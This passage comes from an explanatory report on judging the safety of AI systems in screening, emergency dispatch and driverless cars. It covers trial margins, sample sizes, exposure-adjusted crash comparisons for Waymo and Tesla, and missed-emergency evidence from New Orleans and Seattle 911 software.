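The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI-supported method narrowly met the agreed test for non-inferiority, which set a margin of 20% and so required the upper end of the interval to be below 1.20. NDTV reported a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the confidence interval includes both a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

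The trial was also small for its margin, despite including more than 100,000 women. If both groups had had 88 interval cancers, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34 and the AI-supported method would have failed. With so few cancers, the method's interval cancer rate in the sample had to be about 11% lower than that of standard reading to show that it was not 20% worse. A method exactly as good as standard reading would have passed less than a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would have required roughly 250,000 women in each group.

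The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the extra detections are mostly a real benefit, because most of those cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

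MASAI's designers checked safety before the interval cancer results were available. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they compared detection at screening after the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. This comparison would have shown a large fall in detection long before the two years of follow-up ended. The Straits Times reported that the final result applies to one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

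### How many emergencies a trial needs

For a non-inferiority trial of missed emergencies, the number of at-risk calls in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²,

where p is the miss rate, assumed to be the same in both groups, and δ is the margin. The 1.96 limits to 2.5% the chance of passing a system that is worse by the full margin. The 0.84 provides 80% power, which here means an 80% chance of passing a system that is exactly as good as the current service.

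Suppose the current service misses 2 emergencies in 1,000 and the centre would tolerate 1 more. Then

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.001² ≈ 31,300.

If the systems were equally good, each group would have about 63 misses, and the margin is about 31 extra misses. The difference between two counts of 63 typically varies by about 11 (the square root of 63 + 63) through chance, so the margin is 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times the chance variation.

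| Miss rate now | Margin | At-risk calls in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% (Copenhagen's dispatchers, all arrests) | 5 points | 1,100 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 31,300 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 125,000 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.1 million |

Copenhagen receives about 130,000 emergency calls a year. At the rate in the trial, about 850 of these would be cardiac arrests, so the city could complete the trial in the first row in about two and a half years. If at-risk calls were as rare as cardiac arrests, the trial in the second row would take Copenhagen 73 years, or it would take 30 cities of that size about two and a half years. No plausible trial of emergency calls could meet the requirement in the last row. For failures that rare, a trial can still measure delays and more common errors, but the claim about the rare failure needs other evidence.

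Halving the margin quadruples the number of participants a trial needs, so researchers are under pressure to choose a generous one. If the existing miss rate is 2 in 1,000, even a margin of 1 in 1,000 would let through a system that misses 50% more emergencies, which is 100 more people in every 100,000 emergencies. MASAI's margin of 20% would have allowed about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether such increases are acceptable depends on what the service gains in return, and the people who bear the extra risk may not be the ones who benefit from shorter queues.

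Margins can also accumulate. If each new version's miss rate can be up to 20% higher than the previous version's, four successive versions could all pass and still double the original miss rate (1.2⁴ = 2.07). Comparing every version with the original service avoids this, provided the original's performance is still known.

A badly run trial can make a poor system look non-inferior, because anything that makes the two groups more alike brings the difference closer to zero. In Copenhagen, the lower end of the interval was −1.6 points, so the alert would have passed if a margin of 2 points had been set in advance. But an alert that every dispatcher ignored would tend to pass too. A non-inferiority trial of software that advises people therefore has to report how often they followed the advice, as the Swedish dispatch trial did.

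### Randomising calls, shifts or centres

Randomising individual calls is the most efficient design, but it works only if what happens on one call doesn't affect the others. This is roughly true of a cardiac-arrest alert, but not of software that answers a non-emergency line so that operators can reach 911 calls sooner, because it shortens the queue for callers in both groups. A steady run of false alerts also affects both groups if it makes dispatchers less attentive. Measuring such effects requires switching the software on or off for a whole shift or centre.

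Switching AI on and off at random within a team can also be dangerous. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a trial, at four stroke centres in the Houston area, of software that detects a blocked artery in the brain and alerts the staff. The researchers used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every centre starts without the software and the centres adopt it one after another in random order. They chose this over randomising individual patients partly because they feared that uncertainty about whether an alert would arrive could harm patients.

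*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with the same design in four South Korean hospitals. Software made by VUNO, which employs some of the researchers, predicts cardiac arrest on the ward from four vital signs. The hospitals switched to it in steps over a year, and results should follow in 2027. The researchers assumed that 6.7% of the patients the software flags would have an arrest under usual care, and that using it would reduce this rate by 40%.

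On those assumptions, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 2,200 flagged patients. The stepped-wedge trial needs 7,002, about three times as many, because patients in the same hospital resemble one another and each hospital changes over time. If the true reduction were 20%, either design would need more than four times as many patients. A smaller effect is quite possible. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier trials of AI warnings on hospital wards. One found fewer deaths, but the other, in which the warning system only displayed the risk on a screen, found no improvement in outcomes.

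Like the Copenhagen trial, this one restricts its main analysis to cases that the software flags. The restriction matters more here because the software replaces the hospitals' previous warning scores. The main analysis therefore leaves out patients whom the old score would have flagged but the new software does not. The researchers will compare outcomes among unflagged patients in a secondary analysis, which would show any harm to this group.

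When emergencies are rare, randomising by shift requires fewer cases than randomising by hospital. Clustering multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of at-risk cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Copenhagen would average fewer than one cardiac arrest per eight-hour shift, so randomising by shift would barely increase the sample size. If each cluster were a month, m would be about 70, and even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the number of arrests needed by about 70%. However, with shifts, the same dispatchers would work with the software one day and without it the next, and might carry habits over.

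### The people in the control group

In the control group of the Copenhagen trial, the model flagged 32 people in cardiac arrest whose arrests dispatchers never recognised. Dispatchers didn't see these alerts because the calls had been randomly assigned to the control group, which is hard to accept. However, the alert would not necessarily have helped those 32 people. In the other group, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests with the alert on the screen.

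The usual justification for a control group is *equipoise*, genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. In Copenhagen there was good reason for uncertainty, because most alerts were false and nobody knew how dispatchers would respond to them. The justification weakens as evidence accumulates. In Houston, earlier studies had already reported improvements in care with the software, which was another reason for a design that eventually gave it to every centre. Equipoise also doesn't justify giving the control group less than normal care. Kim and colleagues kept the existing warning scores in the control periods because they considered it unethical to leave at-risk patients unmonitored.

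A caller with a dying relative can't read a consent form, so the trials handled consent in other ways. In Copenhagen the dispatchers gave written consent, and the regional ethics committee ruled that the trial did not need its approval. The Korean researchers did not ask individual patients for consent, and the Houston researchers obtained a waiver. Spangler and colleagues had permission to enrol patients first and write to them afterwards, offering them the chance to withdraw. This respects patients more, but the trial lost 250 of its remaining 1,495 decisions because one refusal removed everyone involved in that decision.

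Spangler and colleagues also reduced the risk by including only patients whom a nurse had already judged low priority. Dispatchers there usually kept an ambulance in reserve for more urgent calls. This was a sensible way to start, but the trial therefore provides no direct evidence about the patients for whom a wrong decision is most likely to be fatal.

In a trial of software meant to answer calls alone, the callers assigned to the software need the most protection. A call-taker could listen to all of their calls and step in when necessary. That would make the trial much safer, but it would then measure the software and the call-taker together, and a centre that later removed the call-taker would be using an untested system.

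## Road records and the comparison of unlike exposure

Records of everyday use can contain far more cases than a trial, but nobody assigns those cases at random, so an AI system and the people doing the same job may face different work. *Non-comparable exposure* is a difference in the mix or difficulty of cases that makes it misleading to compare two raw failure rates. It can make the worse of two drivers look better. The problem is easiest to study on the roads, where there are long records of both miles and crashes.

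### Worse on every road, better on average

Suppose all driving is on motorways or in cities, and people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities. An AI driver crashes 1.2 times per million miles on motorways and 5 times in cities, so it is worse on both. But it does 90% of its driving on motorways, and people do only 30% of theirs there, so its overall rate is 1.58 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.1 for people.

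| | Motorway crashes per million miles | City crashes per million miles | Share of miles on motorways | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 4 | 30% | 3.1 |
| AI driver | 1.2 | 5 | 90% | 1.58 |

The overall rates are

people: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1
AI driver: 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.58.

On the raw figures the AI driver looks twice as safe. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.) To correct it, an analyst works out how often people would crash if they drove the AI's mix of roads:

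0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3.

The AI's rate of 1.58 is 22% higher than that. With more than two kinds of road, the analyst multiplies the human rate on each kind by the AI's share of miles there and adds the results.

One can also reweight the AI's rate to the human mix, which gives 3.86 against the human rate of 3.1, or 25% higher. This estimates what would happen if the AI took over everyone's driving, but it depends mostly on the few miles the AI has driven in cities.

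Collecting more data does not help. After a billion miles, the AI driver would have had about 1,580 crashes, enough to measure its overall rate to within about 5%, and it would still look twice as safe. A call centre can make the same mistake. Software on a non-emergency line will probably miss fewer emergencies per call than 911 call-takers do, even if it is much worse at recognising them, because few callers to that line have an emergency.

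### Matching the miles and the crashes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has made the most detailed attempt to correct for exposure. It publishes its mileage as well as its crashes, and compares its cars with passenger vehicles that people drive in the same counties. The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo's cars have driven few miles. Waymo then weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there, repeating the two-road calculation for many areas.

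Crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A Phoenix fleet exactly as safe as local human drivers would look 71% safer than them if an analyst mistakenly used the San Francisco benchmark.

Waymo can't weight the human benchmark by time of day, because the official figures for human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

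A fair comparison needs similar crashes as well as similar miles. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, including many that are too minor for most people to report to the police. Official figures for human crashes come mainly from police reports, which NHTSA estimates miss 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. If Waymo does this by dividing by 0.68, the human rate rises by 47%, and without the correction its reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

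Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or vehicles are counted. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts a crash whenever one of its vehicles is involved, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make the company's cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

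*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how hard it is to match exposure with public data. It divides incidents from a public database by 23.4 million autonomous miles and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to a national human rate of about 2.1. But the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses, while all the miles were driven in California. The paper advises caution about the comparison.

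Insurance claims provide a second measure that doesn't depend on anyone calling the police. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. By these figures, drivers of the newest cars have only about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general, so the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. An earlier study covering 3.8 million miles had found no bodily-injury claims, which Waymo described as "completely eliminated", but the larger study evidently found some.

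### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* dates the figures to September 2026. The intervals in the last column are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures (about 3, 183 and 80) and don't include any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

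| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The top row depends on very few crashes. Waymo includes a crash there only if the police report confirms a serious injury or a death, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more crashes in that row would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

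The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, a reduction of 96%. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of 48%.

Waymo's own researchers produced these figures. The newest peer-reviewed paper behind them appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. Over those miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Crashes with suspected serious injuries fell by 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The reviewers assessed the method and the earlier results, but not the 215 million miles added since.

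Waymo also pools the records of every software version since the service began. Subtracting the March 2026 totals from the June ones leaves roughly 27 injury crashes in the latest 51 million miles, or about 0.5 per million, compared with 0.71 before. That could be a real improvement, but with only 27 crashes it could also be chance.

### An outside count

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of the American motor insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported human crashes by removing the automated vehicles' trivial crashes, rather than by adding an estimate of the missing human ones. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that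 test, even with the doubtful cases included, and most of the rest were scrapes.

Of the 159 that passed, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding motorways.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
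| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers and had 81% fewer injury crashes. They rarely ran into the car ahead. They may also have been hit from behind less often, but the uncertainty interval for that comparison includes no difference.

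Teoh and colleagues did not reweight the human rate to match Waymo's mix of cities. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Applying the two-road method to their city figures lowers the human rate from 4.06 to about 3.84, and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%. This correction reverses the result in the invented example but has little effect here, because human crash rates do not differ much across the four urban areas.

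Waymo's advantage over human drivers was much smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%). In Austin, its crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there, far too few to draw a conclusion.

The weakest part of the method is the judgement about which crashes count. As a check, the researchers searched the company reports for signs of police involvement. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They took this to mean that they had, if anything, counted too many. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with signs of police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Police may attend a minor crash because a driverless car is involved, so 180 is not necessarily the right number either. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its rate 64% below the human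 one.

About half of Waymo's cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which reduces injuries even if the driving is no better. When the car was empty, 81% of crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when it was occupied. Empty cars can't explain the fall in crashes of all kinds, and they have no effect on airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

The researchers are independent of Waymo, but they had to rely on its mileage data, and two of them had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes suitable mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage data, so it includes every company that reports crashes. This method can show that a smaller share of a company's crashes happen at intersections,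 but not whether its vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers.

### Whether fatal crashes can be compared yet

The IIHS study found that driverless Waymo cars were involved in no fatal crashes over 50 million miles, while human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1.1 involvements on average. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

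About six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles, and Waymo's record would be significantly different statistically only if it had been in one or none. It has been in at least one. In September 2025, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and another vehicle then struck the rider. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for one. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths.

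Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes that people cause, but it can't include a fatal crash that only software would cause.

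### Tesla and the driver who is still there

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's headline comparisons have been much cruder than Waymo's. Hareyan reported that for the third quarter of 2025, the company claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles for drivers using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. Tesla later reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

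Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, showed that FSD's measured safety advantage depends heavily on which vehicles it is compared with. In the November 2025 figures he examined, Teslas using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, 5.9 times the average American vehicle's 1.5 million. Teslas that people drove themselves, with automatic emergency braking and similar features, went 5 million miles, which reduces the ratio to 1.8.

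Most of the headline advantage therefore belongs to Teslas in general, whether or not FSD is on. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many safety features, but if the insurance figures for new cars are any guide, age probably explains only a small part of the gap. Tesla owners may also be more careful drivers, or live in places with better roads. The national figure also includes crashes in which a car was towed away but no airbag inflated, and Tesla's doesn't.

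The "US average" also relies partly on Tesla's own data. Tesla says the government sources don't suitably separate motorways from other roads, so it applied the split from its manually driven cars to the national rate. An error in that split would distort the comparison on both kinds of road.

Tesla's current method is better. Its *Article 39* dashboard, prepared to support European approval, compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have the active safety features, separately for each class of road. The motorway ratio below comes from the 44.7% reduction that EVWire reported from the dashboard.

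| Type of road, North America, 2025 | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions, FSD rate / manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.55 |
| Main roads | 11% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.60 |

Drivers use FSD disproportionately on motorways, as in the invented example. If other roads are three times as dangerous as motorways, as Tesla's US average implies, this difference in use alone would make FSD look 17% safer than manual driving, even if the two were equally safe on every road. Comparing each type of road separately removes this bias, and FSD still has the lower rate in all four comparisons.

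Within each class of road, however, the driver decides when to turn the system on. Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare. If so, the driver has to handle the worst glare, and any crash there may count as a manual-driving crash.

The driver also prevents crashes that the software would have caused. Suppose FSD alone would have a major collision every 50,000 miles, and the driver prevents 99% of them. The recorded rate would then be one per 5 million miles, close to what Tesla reports. The rate would be the same if FSD alone had a major collision every million miles and the driver prevented 80% of them. The figures are a reasonable measure of software and driver together, but they can't show how safe the car would be without a driver supervising it.

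Crashes can also go uncounted. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. In rare cases, the crashes that matter most are missing. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged.

Noah Goodall, a civil engineer, has tried to adjust Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for differences in exposure. *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading* (thevergetoday.pages.dev) reports that he thought the November 2025 figures looked fairly good on the surface but put "very little faith" in them because of what he called the company's past deceptions. Outsiders can't verify the figures because Tesla withholds crash-report details that other companies publish.

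### Minor crashes as a stand-in for fatal ones

Because deaths are so rare, one way to estimate them is from minor crashes, assuming that the ratio between the two is the same for software as for people. In the IIHS data, people had about 68 non-fatal injury crashes for every fatal one. At the same ratio, Waymo's 14 injury crashes would correspond to 0.2 fatal ones, against 1.1 for people over the same distance. Because the ratio is fixed, this method always predicts the same percentage reduction in deaths as in injuries.

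Waymo's data allow a partial test of that assumption, using serious injuries in place of deaths. Waymo had 18% as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so the method predicts 18% of that, or about 10, for Waymo. It had about three, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The prediction was wrong by a factor of three because Waymo's cars have different kinds of crashes from human drivers, as well as fewer of them. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'. Many deaths in crashes with human drivers also involve drunk driving, speeding or unfastened seat belts, and a driverless car removes the first two.

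Here the error made Waymo look worse than it was, but the same error could make a system look safer than it is. Suppose human drivers have 200 minor crashes and one death over some distance, and a new system has only 100 minor crashes over the same distance. The method predicts half a death. If the system brakes well in traffic but sometimes fails to see a stationary lorry at motorway speed, there could be two deaths. Its record of minor crashes would still look excellent, because failing to see the lorry seldom causes a minor crash.

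Events short of a crash are an even less certain guide to safety. Tesla reports 74% to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than with manual driving. That may mean fewer dangerous situations, but FSD can also brake by itself, so the emergency system may activate less often in the same situations. In a call centre, the most common and easily counted errors might be noise complaints sent to the wrong department, and software could eliminate all of them without getting better at recognising a stroke.

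### What adjustment cannot repair

Analysts can adjust only for measured differences, but they can calculate how large an unmeasured one would have to be to explain a result. Waymo's injury rate is 5.6 times lower than its benchmark, so its miles would have to be 5.6 times less dangerous than the analysis assumes. Removing the correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. If injuries had been as common in its empty cars as in its occupied ones, that would account for roughly another 1.4. With both changes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% below the benchmark. By contrast, an unmeasured factor of 1.8 would explain all of FSD's advantage on motorways in the figures Koopman examined, and the effect of drivers choosing when to use it could plausibly be that large.

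Weighting cannot supply results for situations the system avoids. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The cities it serves get no appreciable snow, and it paused its motorway service in May 2026. The human crash rate on a snowy motorway is known, but Waymo has no rate to compare with it.

A system that avoids difficult cases can also improve its own record while making the service worse. Suppose a call centre receives 900 clear emergencies and 100 confusing ones. Its staff miss 5% of the clear emergencies and 55% of the confusing ones, or 100 in all. The centre then gives the clear calls to software, which misses 6% of them and transfers the confusing calls to the staff. The recorded miss rate is now 6% for the software and 55% for the staff, but the service misses 109 emergencies instead of 100. To avoid being misled, the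 centre has to compare the whole service before and after the change, or compare software and staff on the same calls.

The human benchmark is uncertain too. IIHS found about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles in both the Phoenix and San Francisco areas. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark is also about 1.3 in Phoenix, but about 4.6 in San Francisco. The San Francisco figures probably differ mainly because IIHS averaged over a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice comes closer to comparing like with like, but it changes the result considerably. Waymo's San Francisco crash rate is 90% lower than its own benchmark and 47% lower than the IIHS one.

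Waymo's benchmark can also change even if people drive the same way. Between the March and June editions, the San Francisco benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71, perhaps because Waymo's cars had spread into quieter districts. Waymo's confidence intervals also do not account for uncertainty in the correction for unreported crashes, which may differ between cities.

All of these benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. Comparing the cars with careful drivers would require counts of both the crashes careful people have and the miles they drive, and nobody records the miles. Britain's draft standard for automated vehicles, a competent and careful human driver, therefore has no measured crash rate.

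## Records from emergency call centres that use AI

American emergency call centres that use AI mostly publish how much work the software saves their staff. They rarely publish how many emergencies it missed, whereas Waymo publishes both its crashes and the miles its cars have driven. New Orleans is a partial exception, because its 911 agency says it checked every call the software handled over three months and found no mistakes.

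### What the software in New Orleans does

Karl Fasold, who directs New Orleans's 911 agency, says in WWL's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each car crash brings in 20 or more calls. Since autumn 2023 the agency has used software from Carbyne to handle the repeat calls. According to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the software answers only when all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash, and any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human operator.

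If a caller confirms that they are calling about a particular crash, the software tells them that 911 already knows about it. It asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have something to add, and tells the rest that they may hang up. According to Fox News, the software cannot end a call, send help or decide how urgent a call is.

The agency published these rules in response to a false headline. In August 2026 it discovered a Shreveport Times article, *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026), which said the city was testing a new tool. The full headline ended with "instead of a human". The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*. The Shreveport Times' parent company replaced the headline on 10 August, and the newspaper had apologised by the next day, according to Orleans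 Parish Communication District's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026).

GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* and IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* are more careful, but they also leave out a condition. They describe software that takes any call from near a known crash, but it takes those calls only when all the operators are busy. Those callers would otherwise wait in a queue, so the software should be compared with waiting. If it also answered callers whom a person could have answered at once, even a few mistakes would be harder to justify.

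### Three months without a known mistake

The agency hasn't published how many calls it checked. The best available figure comes from Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, which reports more than 3,500 "events" over 90 days, or about 39 a day. Carbyne doesn't define an event or say whether the agency checked the same 90 days.

Each of the 39 events a day is probably one call. If each were a crash that prompted 20 calls, crashes would account for about 780 of the city's thousand or so daily emergency calls. Carbyne's estimate of the time saved also fits one call per event. The company expects the software to take six of every 20 calls about a crash and save up to 16 minutes, or about 2.7 minutes for each call it takes. At 39 calls a day, that is about an hour and three quarters, close to the two hours that Fasold gave GovTech. But the agency told IBTimes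 UK that the software handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls, so the true number of calls could be much higher.

If the software handled 3,500 calls without a mistake, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its error rate over all calls at about 1 in 1,170. Most of these callers were reporting a crash that 911 already knew about. The at-risk cases are the callers near the crash who had a separate emergency, and nobody has published how many there were. If, for illustration, they made up 1% of the calls, there were 35 of them, and the upper bound on the share that the software mishandled is about 8%. At 5% of calls the bound would be 1.7%, and at 0.2% it would be 35%.

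The record therefore does not rule out that the software turns away one in twelve of the callers who most need a person. Such a high rate is unlikely, because any answer other than "yes" returns the caller to the queue. That reassurance comes from the design, and the three months of calls add little to it.

What the agency counted as a mistake also matters. Its spokesman told IBTimes UK that all the calls were "processed properly" but did not say how the agency measured this. *New Orleans Becomes First US City To Deploy AI For 911 Calls*, on the blog The WinePress, reproduces a fuller answer that Fasold gave a local television station. He said there were no false positives or false negatives, meaning that the AI handled the calls it should have and tried to handle no others. This measures whether the software followed its rules, but a call can pass that test and still end badly. For example,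 a passer-by might say yes and hang up without mentioning that one of the drivers has stopped breathing, because he assumes that 911 knows.

The agency does not routinely follow up with such callers. According to Fox News, if someone hangs up while waiting for a person, staff ring back after working through the queue. But Fasold told WWL that a caller who says yes to the AI and then hangs up has not abandoned the call, so staff don't have to ring back. He sees this as an advantage, and it is for most callers, but a return call might have revealed a mistake. If the recordings reveal only half of the mishandled emergencies, the bound rises from 8% to 16%.

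The agency could still check, because it keeps the recordings and the callers' numbers. It could look for callers who rang 911 again within a few hours, and for ambulances later sent to the same block for another reason.

The most serious known test of the software came after the three months. During the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd, the AI answered the first two 911 calls and then passed them to a person. According to GovTech, the system listed the attack as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds. The safeguard worked, since both callers reached a person. But the software did answer two calls about a mass killing, and Fasold's definition doesn't make clear whether that counts as a false positive. (It is also unclear which reported crash triggered the software, if these were the first two calls.)

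The agency may have much better evidence than it has published. At 39 calls a day, the software would have handled about 40,000 calls by August 2026. If 1% of those were at-risk cases and the agency could show that none went wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate for such cases would be about 0.7%. The agency says its compliance team has "heavily audited" the software, but it has given results only for the first three months.

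### Seattle's prompts to withhold an ambulance

Seattle uses AI to help make a more dangerous decision, whether to send an ambulance right away or transfer the caller to a nurse line. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti has listened to the fire department's medical calls since December 2023. When it detects a caller whose problem seems minor, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the call. The dispatcher can ignore the prompt without penalty.

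In the Copenhagen trial, the software looked for the sickest callers, so a false alert could send an ambulance unnecessarily. In Seattle, a false prompt can delay an ambulance for someone who needs one. The city's usual limits on ambulance response times don't apply to nurse-line callers, who may wait hours, and the city doesn't track those waits.

The fire department's only published result is that transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%. (A 2024 press release from Corti put the rise at 50%, which the department later corrected.) Dispatchers now transfer 132 callers for every 100 they used to transfer, and the safety of the prompts depends mainly on what was wrong with the additional 32. The prompts freed ambulances with little risk to callers if these people had sprained ankles, but may have done serious harm if one of them had a heart attack that felt like indigestion. The department told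 Beekman that it has no figures to share on whether callers are better or worse off.

The department also hoped that the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line more consistently. Its medical director, Michael Sayre, said they didn't, but he also said in 2025 that the department had "validated that this AI system can work". He wanted to use it next for more serious calls. A rise in transfers, if the prompts caused it, shows that the software can influence dispatchers, but not that it influences them correctly.

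In 2022, before the live prompts were introduced, Pamela Hogan called 911 and the dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and died in her apartment without receiving care. Her death is the one most closely associated with the nurse line, and her estate is suing. Because the case predates the prompts, it is no evidence against the AI, but it shows how badly a transfer can end, and the same relaxed limits still apply.

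Seattle did not tell callers that it was using AI on their calls. Someone who waited hours for an ambulance would have had no reason to suspect the software, so complaints are a poor way to find its errors. The department could instead match transferred callers to records of later ambulance journeys, hospital admissions and deaths, and compare the results from before and after December 2023.

### Workload figures from three counties and cities

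Lake County in Indiana, Norfolk in Virginia and Craighead County in Arkansas use AI to answer non-emergency lines. All three have published figures for the work it saves, but none has published figures for missed emergencies.

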